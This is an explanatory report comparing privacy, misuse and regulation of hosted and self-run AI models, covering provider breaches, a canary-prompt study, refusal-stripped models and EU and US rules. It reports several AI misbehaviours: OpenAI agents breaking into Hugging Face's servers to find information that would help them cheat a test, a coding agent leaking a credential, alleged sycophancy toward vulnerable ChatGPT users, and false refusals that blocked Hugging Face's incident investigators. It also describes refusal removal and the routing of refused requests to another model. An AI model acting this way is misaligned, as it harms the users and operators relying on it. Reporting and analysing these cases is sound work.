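Hosted services have also exposed their users' data, sometimes through the same basic error as leaving an Ollama server open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, which runs a widely used chatbot, had left a database online without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem.

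In March 2023, a bug in the software of OpenAI's ChatGPT service showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

Users have published conversations without realising how widely they could be seen. In 2025, ChatGPT let people who shared a conversation through a link also make it discoverable by search engines. Strangers found personal conversations in search results, and OpenAI removed the option. Better server security wouldn't have prevented this, because nobody had broken into the servers.

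A court can also make a provider keep data it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, during the *New York Times*' copyright suit, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including logs of conversations users had deleted. The order didn't cover business customers with zero data retention, and OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. A court could order the hospital group to preserve its own logs, but the group would know about the order and would still hold the data.

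In October 2026, eSecurity Planet reported that agents run by the security startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that it did not affect their conversations.

### Two million marked prompts

Outsiders can't scan a provider's internal logs as they can scan an open server, so Moore's team at the security company Dragos planted traceable secrets in prompts (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Between July and November 2026, the team sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing its own web link and its own key to an empty account on Amazon's cloud. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use either. Each secret went to only one provider in one request, so if someone tried a key, the researchers could tell which request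 it had come from.

Their results pointed to breaches at three or more companies that host models. In the largest case, intruders stole a couple of hundred keys, tried some within hours, and used them to send tens of thousands of requests to Amazon. Cybernews notes that the intruders almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, since the companies were processing them alongside the marked ones. All three companies learned of the breach from the researchers. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that some stolen prompts came from requests the host had rejected before they reached a model, which Moore took as a sign that the intruders were copying data where requests entered.

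The method can show that someone read a prompt, but silence doesn't show that a prompt stayed private. Suppose a thief tries each stolen key with probability q, independently of the others. If the thief has n of the marked keys,

chance of detecting the theft = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1%, the researchers have an 87% chance of detecting a theft of 200 marked keys but only about a 10% chance of detecting a theft of 10. A thief interested in medical records might never try the keys. Moore's count of breaches is therefore a minimum.

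Some of the stolen prompts had come with a request for zero data retention. The provider still has to process such a prompt, and an intruder can copy it then. The researchers also found resellers who used ordinary logging to read and keep their customers' prompts. These resellers sold access through a marketplace that gives each request to the lowest bidder, and some appeared to be individuals working from home.

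A Chinese AI lab's systems visited links from more than half of the prompts the researchers sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the requests that asked for no data collection or zero retention. Visiting a link can expose data because some private documents open for anyone who has the address. The Chinese developer MiniMax later said that its security system had been copying links from some forwarded requests and automatically visiting some of them, according to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a digest by the online community anoni.net. MiniMax switched this off on the routes it had identified. Apart from the link visits, it found no disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked.

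ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises three other companies' explanations. At Together AI, an AI coding agent exposed a password-like credential, and an outsider used it to download stored prompts from June and July. At Phala, an attacker took over a server that was handling requests for a DeepSeek model in October. At Novita, a routing mistake forwarded some customers' requests to MiniMax's own service from late May until November 11.

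OpenRouter responded by removing three providers and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 model listings, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name the three providers, and outside accounts differ on which they were. OpenRouter said nobody had breached its own systems and that it would start running similar tests itself.

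These cases matter to anyone who chooses an open-weight model for privacy but doesn't have the hardware to run it. Someone who rents the model from a host depends on that host's security and on any company it forwards requests to. Dealing directly with the company that runs the model removes some of these intermediaries, but that company could still be breached.

Some hosts offer private inference, which is meant to keep even the host from reading customers' prompts. The customer's prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a protected machine, whose hardware signs a certificate showing which code is running. The customer's software can check the certificate before sending anything. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, notes that Phala offers only this kind of service, yet it was among the companies with a breach. A certificate can confirm that the machine is running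 the published code, but that code may still have a flaw. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference too.

### One large breach and many small ones

To compare hosted services with self-run copies, researchers would need the same figure for both:

exposure rate = prompts that outsiders obtained ÷ all prompts handled

For self-run copies, they know neither number. The scans count open servers, not stolen prompts, and the estimates vary widely. Morgan says that about 10 million developers use Ollama every month, which gives a rough idea of scale:

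| Count of open Ollama servers | Number | Per 100 monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7, one day in November 2026 | 7,675 | 0.08 |
| SentinelLABS, persistent core | About 23,000 | 0.23 |
| SentinelLABS, all servers over 293 days | 175,108 | 1.8 |
| Cyera's estimate, May 2026 | About 300,000 | 3.0 |

The last column isn't an exposure rate, because one server may have a single user or hundreds, some people run several servers, and many use Ollama only on their own computer. The highest count is 39 times the lowest, mainly because the companies counted different things over different periods.

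Growth in the number of open servers is just as hard to interpret. Censys found that the number of exposed AI tools rose by more than 60% in nine months (Underhill, 2026, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*). If the number of people running such tools also grew by 60%, the share who left them exposed didn't change. Another scan found 36,769 open AI endpoints, only 2% of which had a login gate (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). But that scan looked for systems reachable from the internet, so it couldn't count the systems that owners had kept off it.

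For hosted models, nobody has published how many customers' prompts the intruders copied, though OpenRouter alone processes about 25 trillion tokens a day. Moore's largest breach involved about 200 keys out of some two million prompts, or 0.01%. That rate can't be applied to ordinary customers, because the researchers chose how many prompts to send to each company, and real customers divide their traffic differently.

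Even complete records might not settle the question soon. If 10 million people all used one provider with a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposed everyone, an average of 100,000 people would be exposed per year. The average would be the same if each person ran their own server with an independent 1% chance each year of exposing their data. With separate servers, the number exposed would be close to 100,000 every year. The single provider would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a breach, and would look safe until a breach exposed all 10 million people.

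Self-run servers aren't fully independent either. A flaw in shared software can put many owners at risk at once, though an attacker still has to reach each server. SentinelLABS found that nearly half of these servers used the same compressed format for their models, and the memory leak affected every copy of Ollama that hadn't received the February update.

Large breaches are also more likely to become public, since a provider has many customers to notify and researchers have reason to test its systems. A shop that leaves its server open may never find out that someone read its emails, or may find out and tell nobody. An average across all these owners would be a poor guide for the clinic. If the clinic runs an updated program on one laptop that accepts no outside connections, it avoids the exposure these scans measured, but anyone who steals the laptop may still be able to read its saved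 chats.

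## Observed misuse, modified models and withdrawn models

The owner of a private server may never notice or report a leak. Altered models are easier to count because people who remove a model's refusals often publish the altered version. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models under one common label for altered models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. CBS News found more than 8,000 under the same label in October.

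### Counts and downloads of altered models

These totals depend on the search terms used. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 for July, but across three labels instead of one. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, had already found about 7,000 using two search words. The label behind the tenfold rise covers only one way of altering a model, so some of the growth may come from people switching to it from other methods.

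Copies inflate the totals too. Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for altered models that people had published between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, which rejected 30% as irrelevant and divided the others into four groups:

| Type of listing | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Newly altered models | 3,471 | 28% |
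| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 | 66% |
| Blends of several models | 547 | 4% |
| Malicious datasets | 178 | 1% |
| Total | 12,360 | |

Fewer than a third of the 12,360 listings are distinct altered models. Most are copies compressed to run on ordinary computers, and three accounts produced over half of those copies. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so all these numbers are approximate.

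The copies make an altered model hard to withdraw. After Garcia and colleagues collected their data, an account and its 936 compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies still circulate. As altering models became much easier, people also published more newly altered models, from about 89 a month until October 2025 to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

The best-known download figure comes from a Financial Times investigation, which appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The developer of one program for removing refusals told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times. Nobody else has confirmed either number. Google replied that all open models face this problem and that it tests its own models rigorously before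 release.

Neither listings nor downloads measure harm. A listed model may have no users. One person may download the same model ten times, and a single download can serve thousands of people if its owner runs it as a chatbot. Two researchers told NPR, the US broadcaster behind the WXXI News story, that some people download altered models to test defences or catch criminals, and that police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

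Estimating harm from download counts requires three fractions that nobody has measured. Suppose one download in 10 leads to regular use, one regular user in 1,000 wants to hurt someone, and the model makes the difference for one in 100 of those people. Then 13 million downloads lead to 13 harmful acts. If all three fractions are ten times as large, the result is 13,000.

An altered model makes a difference only if it gives help that the person couldn't easily get elsewhere, including from an unaltered model. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article about a pilot test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, offers some evidence on this. The testers sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models, including two altered ones, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. On average, the models complied with 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to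 be a researcher. Altering a model therefore made it far more compliant, but someone willing to lie could already get many answers without altering one. The testers asked each question only once and tried no jailbreaks, so a persistent user would probably have got more.

Altered models also vary. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an earlier academic analysis of 8,608 listings, found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to Garcia and colleagues. A model that complies with a request may still answer it poorly. About 41% of the listings Garcia and colleagues found were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a laptop and much less capable than the largest open-weight models.

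Software built on altered models is better evidence that people are using those models. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 such programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A language model classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The largest group, 37%, was general-purpose chatbots. The programs had about 11,600 stars, which are public bookmarks, or an average of seven each. Most of them therefore seem to have attracted little attention, although criminals have good reason to avoid bookmarking them publicly.

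### What providers find in their own logs

A provider can link an account to its requests, and sometimes to the same user's other accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes what the company found this way between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of scientists using Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons.

In one case, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade the immune system, and they planned to do the work at a military institute. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company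 doesn't offer it. The platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide what its customers wrote, and its developers built a way to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

The other four cases show how much depends on what the classifiers cover:

| Research | What the classifiers did | Anthropic's account of Claude's help |
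|---|---|---|
| Bird flu in mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Didn't block it, since the stated aim was to weaken a virus | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules, mainly for painkillers | Mostly let it through | Helped build a catalogue and a design system |
| Redesigned toxins | Mostly let it through | Helped with the research and progress reports |

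Anthropic says it designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, so they weren't meant to stop the last two projects. It banned the researchers behind both projects for using Claude from unsupported regions.

These cases show that scientists at institutions that worry Anthropic use Claude and hide where they are, but not that anyone was making a weapon. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it describes the cases in its report as notable and novel examples, not typical misuse. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't check the company's interpretation because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries. Anthropic also concludes that safe access to advanced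 biology requires verified users and some retention of their data, a conclusion that suits a provider of hosted models.

A provider can also find misuse that would look innocent in any single conversation. One app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged messages with at least 25,000 dating-app users during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot and did not reveal that the apps advertised the invented people as human, so a filter that read one conversation at a time would have had little evidence of misuse.

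OpenAI has published similar cases, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Some users reveal a lot about themselves. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, accounts that were using invented personas to get an influencer to criticise the United States also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports. In other cases OpenAI needs outside help, such as the WhatsApp tip that led it to investigate a Cambodian scam network (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026).

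Totals of banned accounts are harder to interpret than individual cases. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the second half of 2025. That doesn't mean misuse grew eightfold, because Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported regions. Resellers also open thousands of accounts under false identities, so one operation can account for many bans.

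### Why detected cases cluster on hosted services

Nobody publishes reports like these about self-run copies, because nobody can see how people use them. CBS News observes that Anthropic could find the biology cases partly because it runs Claude itself. The number of cases that reach the public is roughly

reported cases = actual cases × chance that someone detects a case × chance that they publish it

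Suppose providers detect 20% of misuse on their services, while police and researchers detect 1% of misuse on self-run copies. To keep the example simple, assume that everyone publishes what they find:

| | Hosted services | Self-run copies |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of detection | 20% | 1% |
| Reported cases | 200 | 100 |

In this example, self-run copies account for ten times as much misuse as hosted services, but a reader of the reports would conclude that hosted services are twice as big a problem. The real detection rates are unknown, so the reports can't show which kind of model people misuse more. Reports can also increase while misuse stays the same, because a provider that hires more investigators will find more cases.

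A well-documented case can still prove that something is possible and show how it happened. The chikungunya case proves that a banned operator can regain access within a week. It can't show how often bans fail or what the scientists would have done without Claude, though their platform already had another company's model available.

Many operations also use more than one model, so even a vigilant provider may see only part of what they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that a Chinese influence operator used more than one. Anthropic describes a researcher in China who used Claude to build software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets, and connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic could examine the requests to Claude but not how the researcher used the other model.

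Court cases have a similar bias. *Guardrails Under Test* says Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The article warns that arrests and prosecutions lag months or years behind events and include only the cases that lead to charges. Investigators can ask a provider for a suspect's chat history, but they may need to seize a laptop to find out that its owner ran a model on it. The number of deaths also doesn't measure the effect of AI, since some attackers might have killed as many people without it.

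The public knows little about the misuse of self-run models, and most of that comes from people who talk about it. WXXI News describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to plan a bombing, and members of a cybercrime forum who discussed removing a model's refusals to make scam calls. Such posts show that some people want to use altered models for crime, but the writers may be boasting. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an analysis of 212 cases that identified eight language models behind services that criminals sell. The services produced phishing emails, fake websites and code for attacks, and some ran on altered models. This is firmer evidence of criminal use than the posts, but it covers only sellers the researchers could find.

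Hosted services may also be unsupervised. In September 2026, SC Media reported that a company had begun offering altered versions of open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, through a website and an API. The company says it wants to help defenders reproduce attacks. It offers an optional moderation layer but hadn't yet introduced robust identity checks. The company could log requests, as Anthropic does, but customers choose its service because it doesn't refuse their requests. A criminal who uses one of the exposed Ollama servers might leave traces that lead only to the server's owner.

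### Child abuse imagery

Altered image models provide the clearest evidence of harm from open weights. Casper and colleagues report that these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. The charity has observed that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where no one is likely to moderate or detect what they make.

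This evidence is less vulnerable to the detection bias because investigators can find images that offenders share, wherever they made them. Investigators will still miss images that nobody shares. The finding also doesn't apply directly to language models. An abuse image is illegal and recognisable in itself, but a phishing email written by a model on a laptop looks much like one written by a hosted chatbot or a human scammer.

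Hosted services can produce such imagery too. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X's AI Chatbot*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office said it was investigating reports that people had used Grok to generate and distribute this material. An investigation isn't a finding of guilt, but if the reports are right, the company behind Grok failed to use controls it had. It could still add a filter or block that function for every user, which no developer can do for an image model on an offender's own computer.

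### The Hugging Face investigation

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 stole passwords and other credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), hosted models blocked the company's investigation because the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

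Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished work in hours that would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials in the log also stayed inside the company. GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's ten technical hacking tasks. That compliance worried the government's testers, but the Hugging Face investigators needed it for their work. They used the model as Z.ai had released it, without removing any refusals.

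OpenAI said that its models had broken in during a test, looking for secret information that would help them cheat. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. So nobody had stolen or published the weights, and OpenAI fully controlled access to the model, but the safeguards around the test failed. Keeping weights private protects against misuse by outsiders, but not against every failure by the developer.

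The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to a trusted access programme, which lets it use OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters. A provider can therefore correct this kind of false refusal for a customer it knows. But Hugging Face needed the access during the attack, and a small company that nobody has vetted could face the same problem if it were attacked.

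Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in reporting this incident, but it says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. One incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct investigators, but it shows that a false refusal can do far more harm than briefly annoying the user.

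### Faults in a service that its provider controls

OpenAI withdrew a faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025. If gpt-oss turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. But ChatGPT's users got the faulty update without choosing it. With a downloaded model, the clinic would have waited longer for a correction, but it could have tested the update first and rejected it.

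The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate state courts on October 14, 2026. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. They also allege that it coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves, and that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety.

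OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It acknowledged that no system can be perfect, pointed to its parental controls and break reminders, and said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the allegations have not been established in court. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) says the incidents in the complaints may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The states say the current version may be no less dangerous. In October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some of the new protections don't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until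 it has a safe product for teenagers.

Even if a court accepts every alleged incident, the lawsuits won't show that hosted models are more harmful than self-run ones. According to the states, ChatGPT has nearly half the American chatbot market, so it would attract more complaints than a rarely used model even if both did the same harm per conversation. Plaintiffs also select the worst examples to support their case. A family that blames ChatGPT for a death can sue the company that runs it and may be able to obtain the conversations. If the same thing happened with a model on a teenager's laptop, the developer might never learn of it, and the family might not know that the conversations existed.

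The lawsuits do test whether central control prevents harm. OpenAI had every control a provider can have, including the ability to monitor conversations and change the model. If the allegations are true, those controls either failed or were not strict enough for years of everyday use by vulnerable people. The states are asking courts to make OpenAI change how ChatGPT operates, especially with young users. OpenAI could apply such a change to all its users at once, but no court order against the company would alter the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

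## Release rules, hosting platforms and law

No court can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Developers can still withhold their next model, websites and cloud companies can refuse to host a model, and governments can regulate developers, hosts and users.

### Three zones for deciding on a release

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published guidance on when a developer should release a model's weights. It adapts an earlier framework that often assumed the developer could control access, monitor use and undo a release. Tse and colleagues identify the measures that depend on this control and propose replacements. They sort models into three zones:

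| Zone | Risk that remains | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the refusals | Publish the weights with documentation and basic safety measures |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra safeguards | Release in stages, admit only vetted researchers, or offer an API while evaluating a weight release |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend the release and reassess |

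Hosted and open-weight models differ most in the yellow zone. The provider of a hosted model can manage this risk by checking who its customers are and filtering what they send and receive. Publishing the weights removes both controls, so the developer has to reduce the risk first or withhold the weights. If a published model later proves to be in the red zone, others have to respond, such as hosting sites and the owners of systems it could attack.

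To place a model, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society could absorb. The last factor can change even if the model doesn't. For example, a model that can exploit a flaw in hospital software becomes less dangerous once hospitals fix it.

The thresholds for open-weight models are lower because users can remove the safeguards. Suppose a hosted model can help with 40% of a set of dangerous tasks, but the provider's safeguards stop nine out of ten attempts. Misusers then succeed about 4% of the time. A developer who considers 4% the limit can let a hosted model reach 40%, but has to stop an open-weight model at 4%. For the open-weight model, the developer also has to count any capability that a well-resourced team could add through further training.

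The framework relies on developers' overall judgement and doesn't supply figures like these. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The framework is also voluntary, so it can't prevent this.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

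Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2, changing only the later training. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai measured a rise from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A developer that relied on the old model's test results would have missed this increase. The framework recommends new tests whenever the training, tools or form of release changes substantially.

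Z.ai first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened it to more users through its API, and published the weights last. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

The two-week delay gave defenders a head start. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, though the people who run that software would still have to install any fixes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the published model. Its restrictions on the model's most sensitive features therefore lasted only until it released the weights.

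### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic has also delayed releases, but of models it hosts itself. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that on November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the pause lasts until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Models already on sale, such as Claude Fable 5.2, remain available.

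Anthropic is using its delay to improve filters that will keep running after release, while Z.ai could use its two-week delay only to study GLM-5.3, strengthen the model's training and help defenders prepare.

Anthropic alone decides when its filters are good enough. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can't verify the company's pauses, and points out that Anthropic released two new models on November 9, three weeks before the announcement. Z.ai also decided for itself when its safety work was complete. But once it published the weights, anyone with enough computing power, including Anthropic, could test the result. Outsiders can't test a model that Anthropic is holding back unless the company gives them access.

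In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards the legislation the company wants. The proposed law would require risk assessments and testing, so a developer would no longer be the only judge of its own models.

### What hosting companies can control

Most people get open-weight models from a few large websites or use them through cloud companies. Tse and colleagues therefore see these websites and companies as the natural place for identity checks and monitoring once a developer has published the weights.

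Hugging Face lets developers gate model downloads. Users have to log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's terms, and the developer can approve each request by hand. Gating gives the developer a record of who downloaded the model and may deter casual misuse, but it doesn't show what people do with the model afterwards. An approved user can also pass a copy to someone the developer would have refused.

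Hugging Face's content policy bans unlawful and abusive material. Users can report a model, and the company can restrict or remove it. In 2022, Hugging Face restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for hateful content. But the company doesn't appear to remove models just because they don't refuse requests, since its site has a searchable label that lists thousands of models altered to stop refusing.

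Removing a model from one site doesn't remove it from others, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope, or from the computers of people who have downloaded it. If ten sites had a copy and each had an independent 90% chance of removing it, the chance that all ten would remove it would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A takedown still makes the model harder to find for people who don't know where else to look. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that the restrictions in an original model's terms of use often disappear when people upload modified versions.

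Cloud companies generally forbid illegal use. A company that serves a model through an API can check for it, but one that only rents out the machine can usually see much less of what its customer's model writes.

Z.ai uses its licence to keep some influence over the largest hosts. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a company that lets others run or fine-tune the model must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months. This requirement could cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But many smaller hosts fall below the limit, probably including those whose customers' prompts leaked through OpenRouter. A criminal running a private copy also has little reason to obey a licence.

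Hosts have the most power over the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because most users have to rent the hardware to run them. Users don't need a host for a model that runs on a laptop once they have downloaded it.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act covers companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, even if they are based elsewhere and charge nothing. They must document the model for regulators, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data, but these duties don't require the model's answers to be true.

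The Act partly exempts open-source models. The first two duties don't apply if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. GLM-5.3 may not qualify because its licence restricts large hosting companies.

The exemption also doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A separate European Commission guideline uses 10²³ calculations as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose.

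A common estimate of training compute is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, so a model of this design would cross the 10²⁵-calculation threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. The models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations to train, which is below even the lower threshold.

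People who modify a model are mostly exempt from these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who changes another company's model takes on a provider's responsibilities only if the change is significant, and the suggested threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model. *Deep Ignorance* restored the removed knowledge with about 1/1,800 of the original training compute. Gomes calls this a blind spot because the most dangerous changes need the least computing power. A lower threshold would cover more of these changes but also burden companies like the shop that fine-tunes a model on its emails.

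The duties on model providers have applied since August 2, 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market at that date. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code acknowledges that published models are hard to monitor, and instead emphasises safeguards and documentation before release.

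The Act also covers deployers of AI in high-risk settings, such as deciding which emergency patients to treat first. They have to follow the provider's instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. An open-source licence doesn't exempt a high-risk system. The clinic employee's question about two drugs probably doesn't make an ordinary chatbot high-risk, but a tool that the hospital group built to choose treatments could be high-risk. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage.

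European data protection law already applies when a clinic uses an AI model to process a patient's letter. The clinic is responsible for the letter whether the model is hosted or runs on the clinic's own laptop. If the model is hosted, the clinic also needs a contract that governs how the host handles the data.

According to Gomes, companies that deploy modified models may also be liable for the damage those models cause under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Liability gives these companies a reason to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning, but it won't deter someone who intends harm and expects to stay anonymous.

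### The American bills

Congress had passed none of the main bills on frontier AI by December 4, 2026. California, New York and Illinois have their own safety laws for the most capable models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Trump administration also runs a nominally voluntary review programme for new models. MacCarthy wrote in August that it apparently left out open-weight models (2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*).

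Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways of shutting their systems down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The last column below infers what each proposal could mean for open weights from the main powers it would create:

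| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Possible effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before an advanced model's release | Could stop publication before anyone has a copy |
| FRONTIER Act | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards | Could block a dangerous model, but most effectively before publication |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions | Could reveal dangers early and discourage some releases |
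| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down | Developers couldn't do this for downloaded copies |

The AI Kill Switch Act's effect on downloadable models depends on its wording. If it required a developer to be able to shut down every copy, nobody could legally publish the weights of an advanced model. If it covered only systems that the developer runs, it would not apply to downloaded copies. Similarly, a licensing law would have to specify whether a company approved to offer a model through an API needs a second approval before publishing the weights. The case for a second approval is strong, because the first would have relied partly on safeguards that publication removes.

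### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

Technology companies campaigned against restrictions before Congress had voted on any of these bills. In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir published a letter defending open weights. It had 25 signatories at first, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. CBS News later reported more than 70, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 by August 3. OpenAI was among the later signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

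The companies accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that more people can find and fix a model's faults if they can inspect it. They also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few companies. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open weights, since they sell chips, rent out computers or host models. But Hugging Face's experience during the July attack supports their argument that defenders need equally capable models.

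Anthropic published Amodei's reply a few days later. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous abilities a public good. Amodei argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't stop criminals and would mainly protect American AI companies from competition. Amodei instead wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker models from start-ups and universities. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from any rule that kept strong open-weight rivals off the market.

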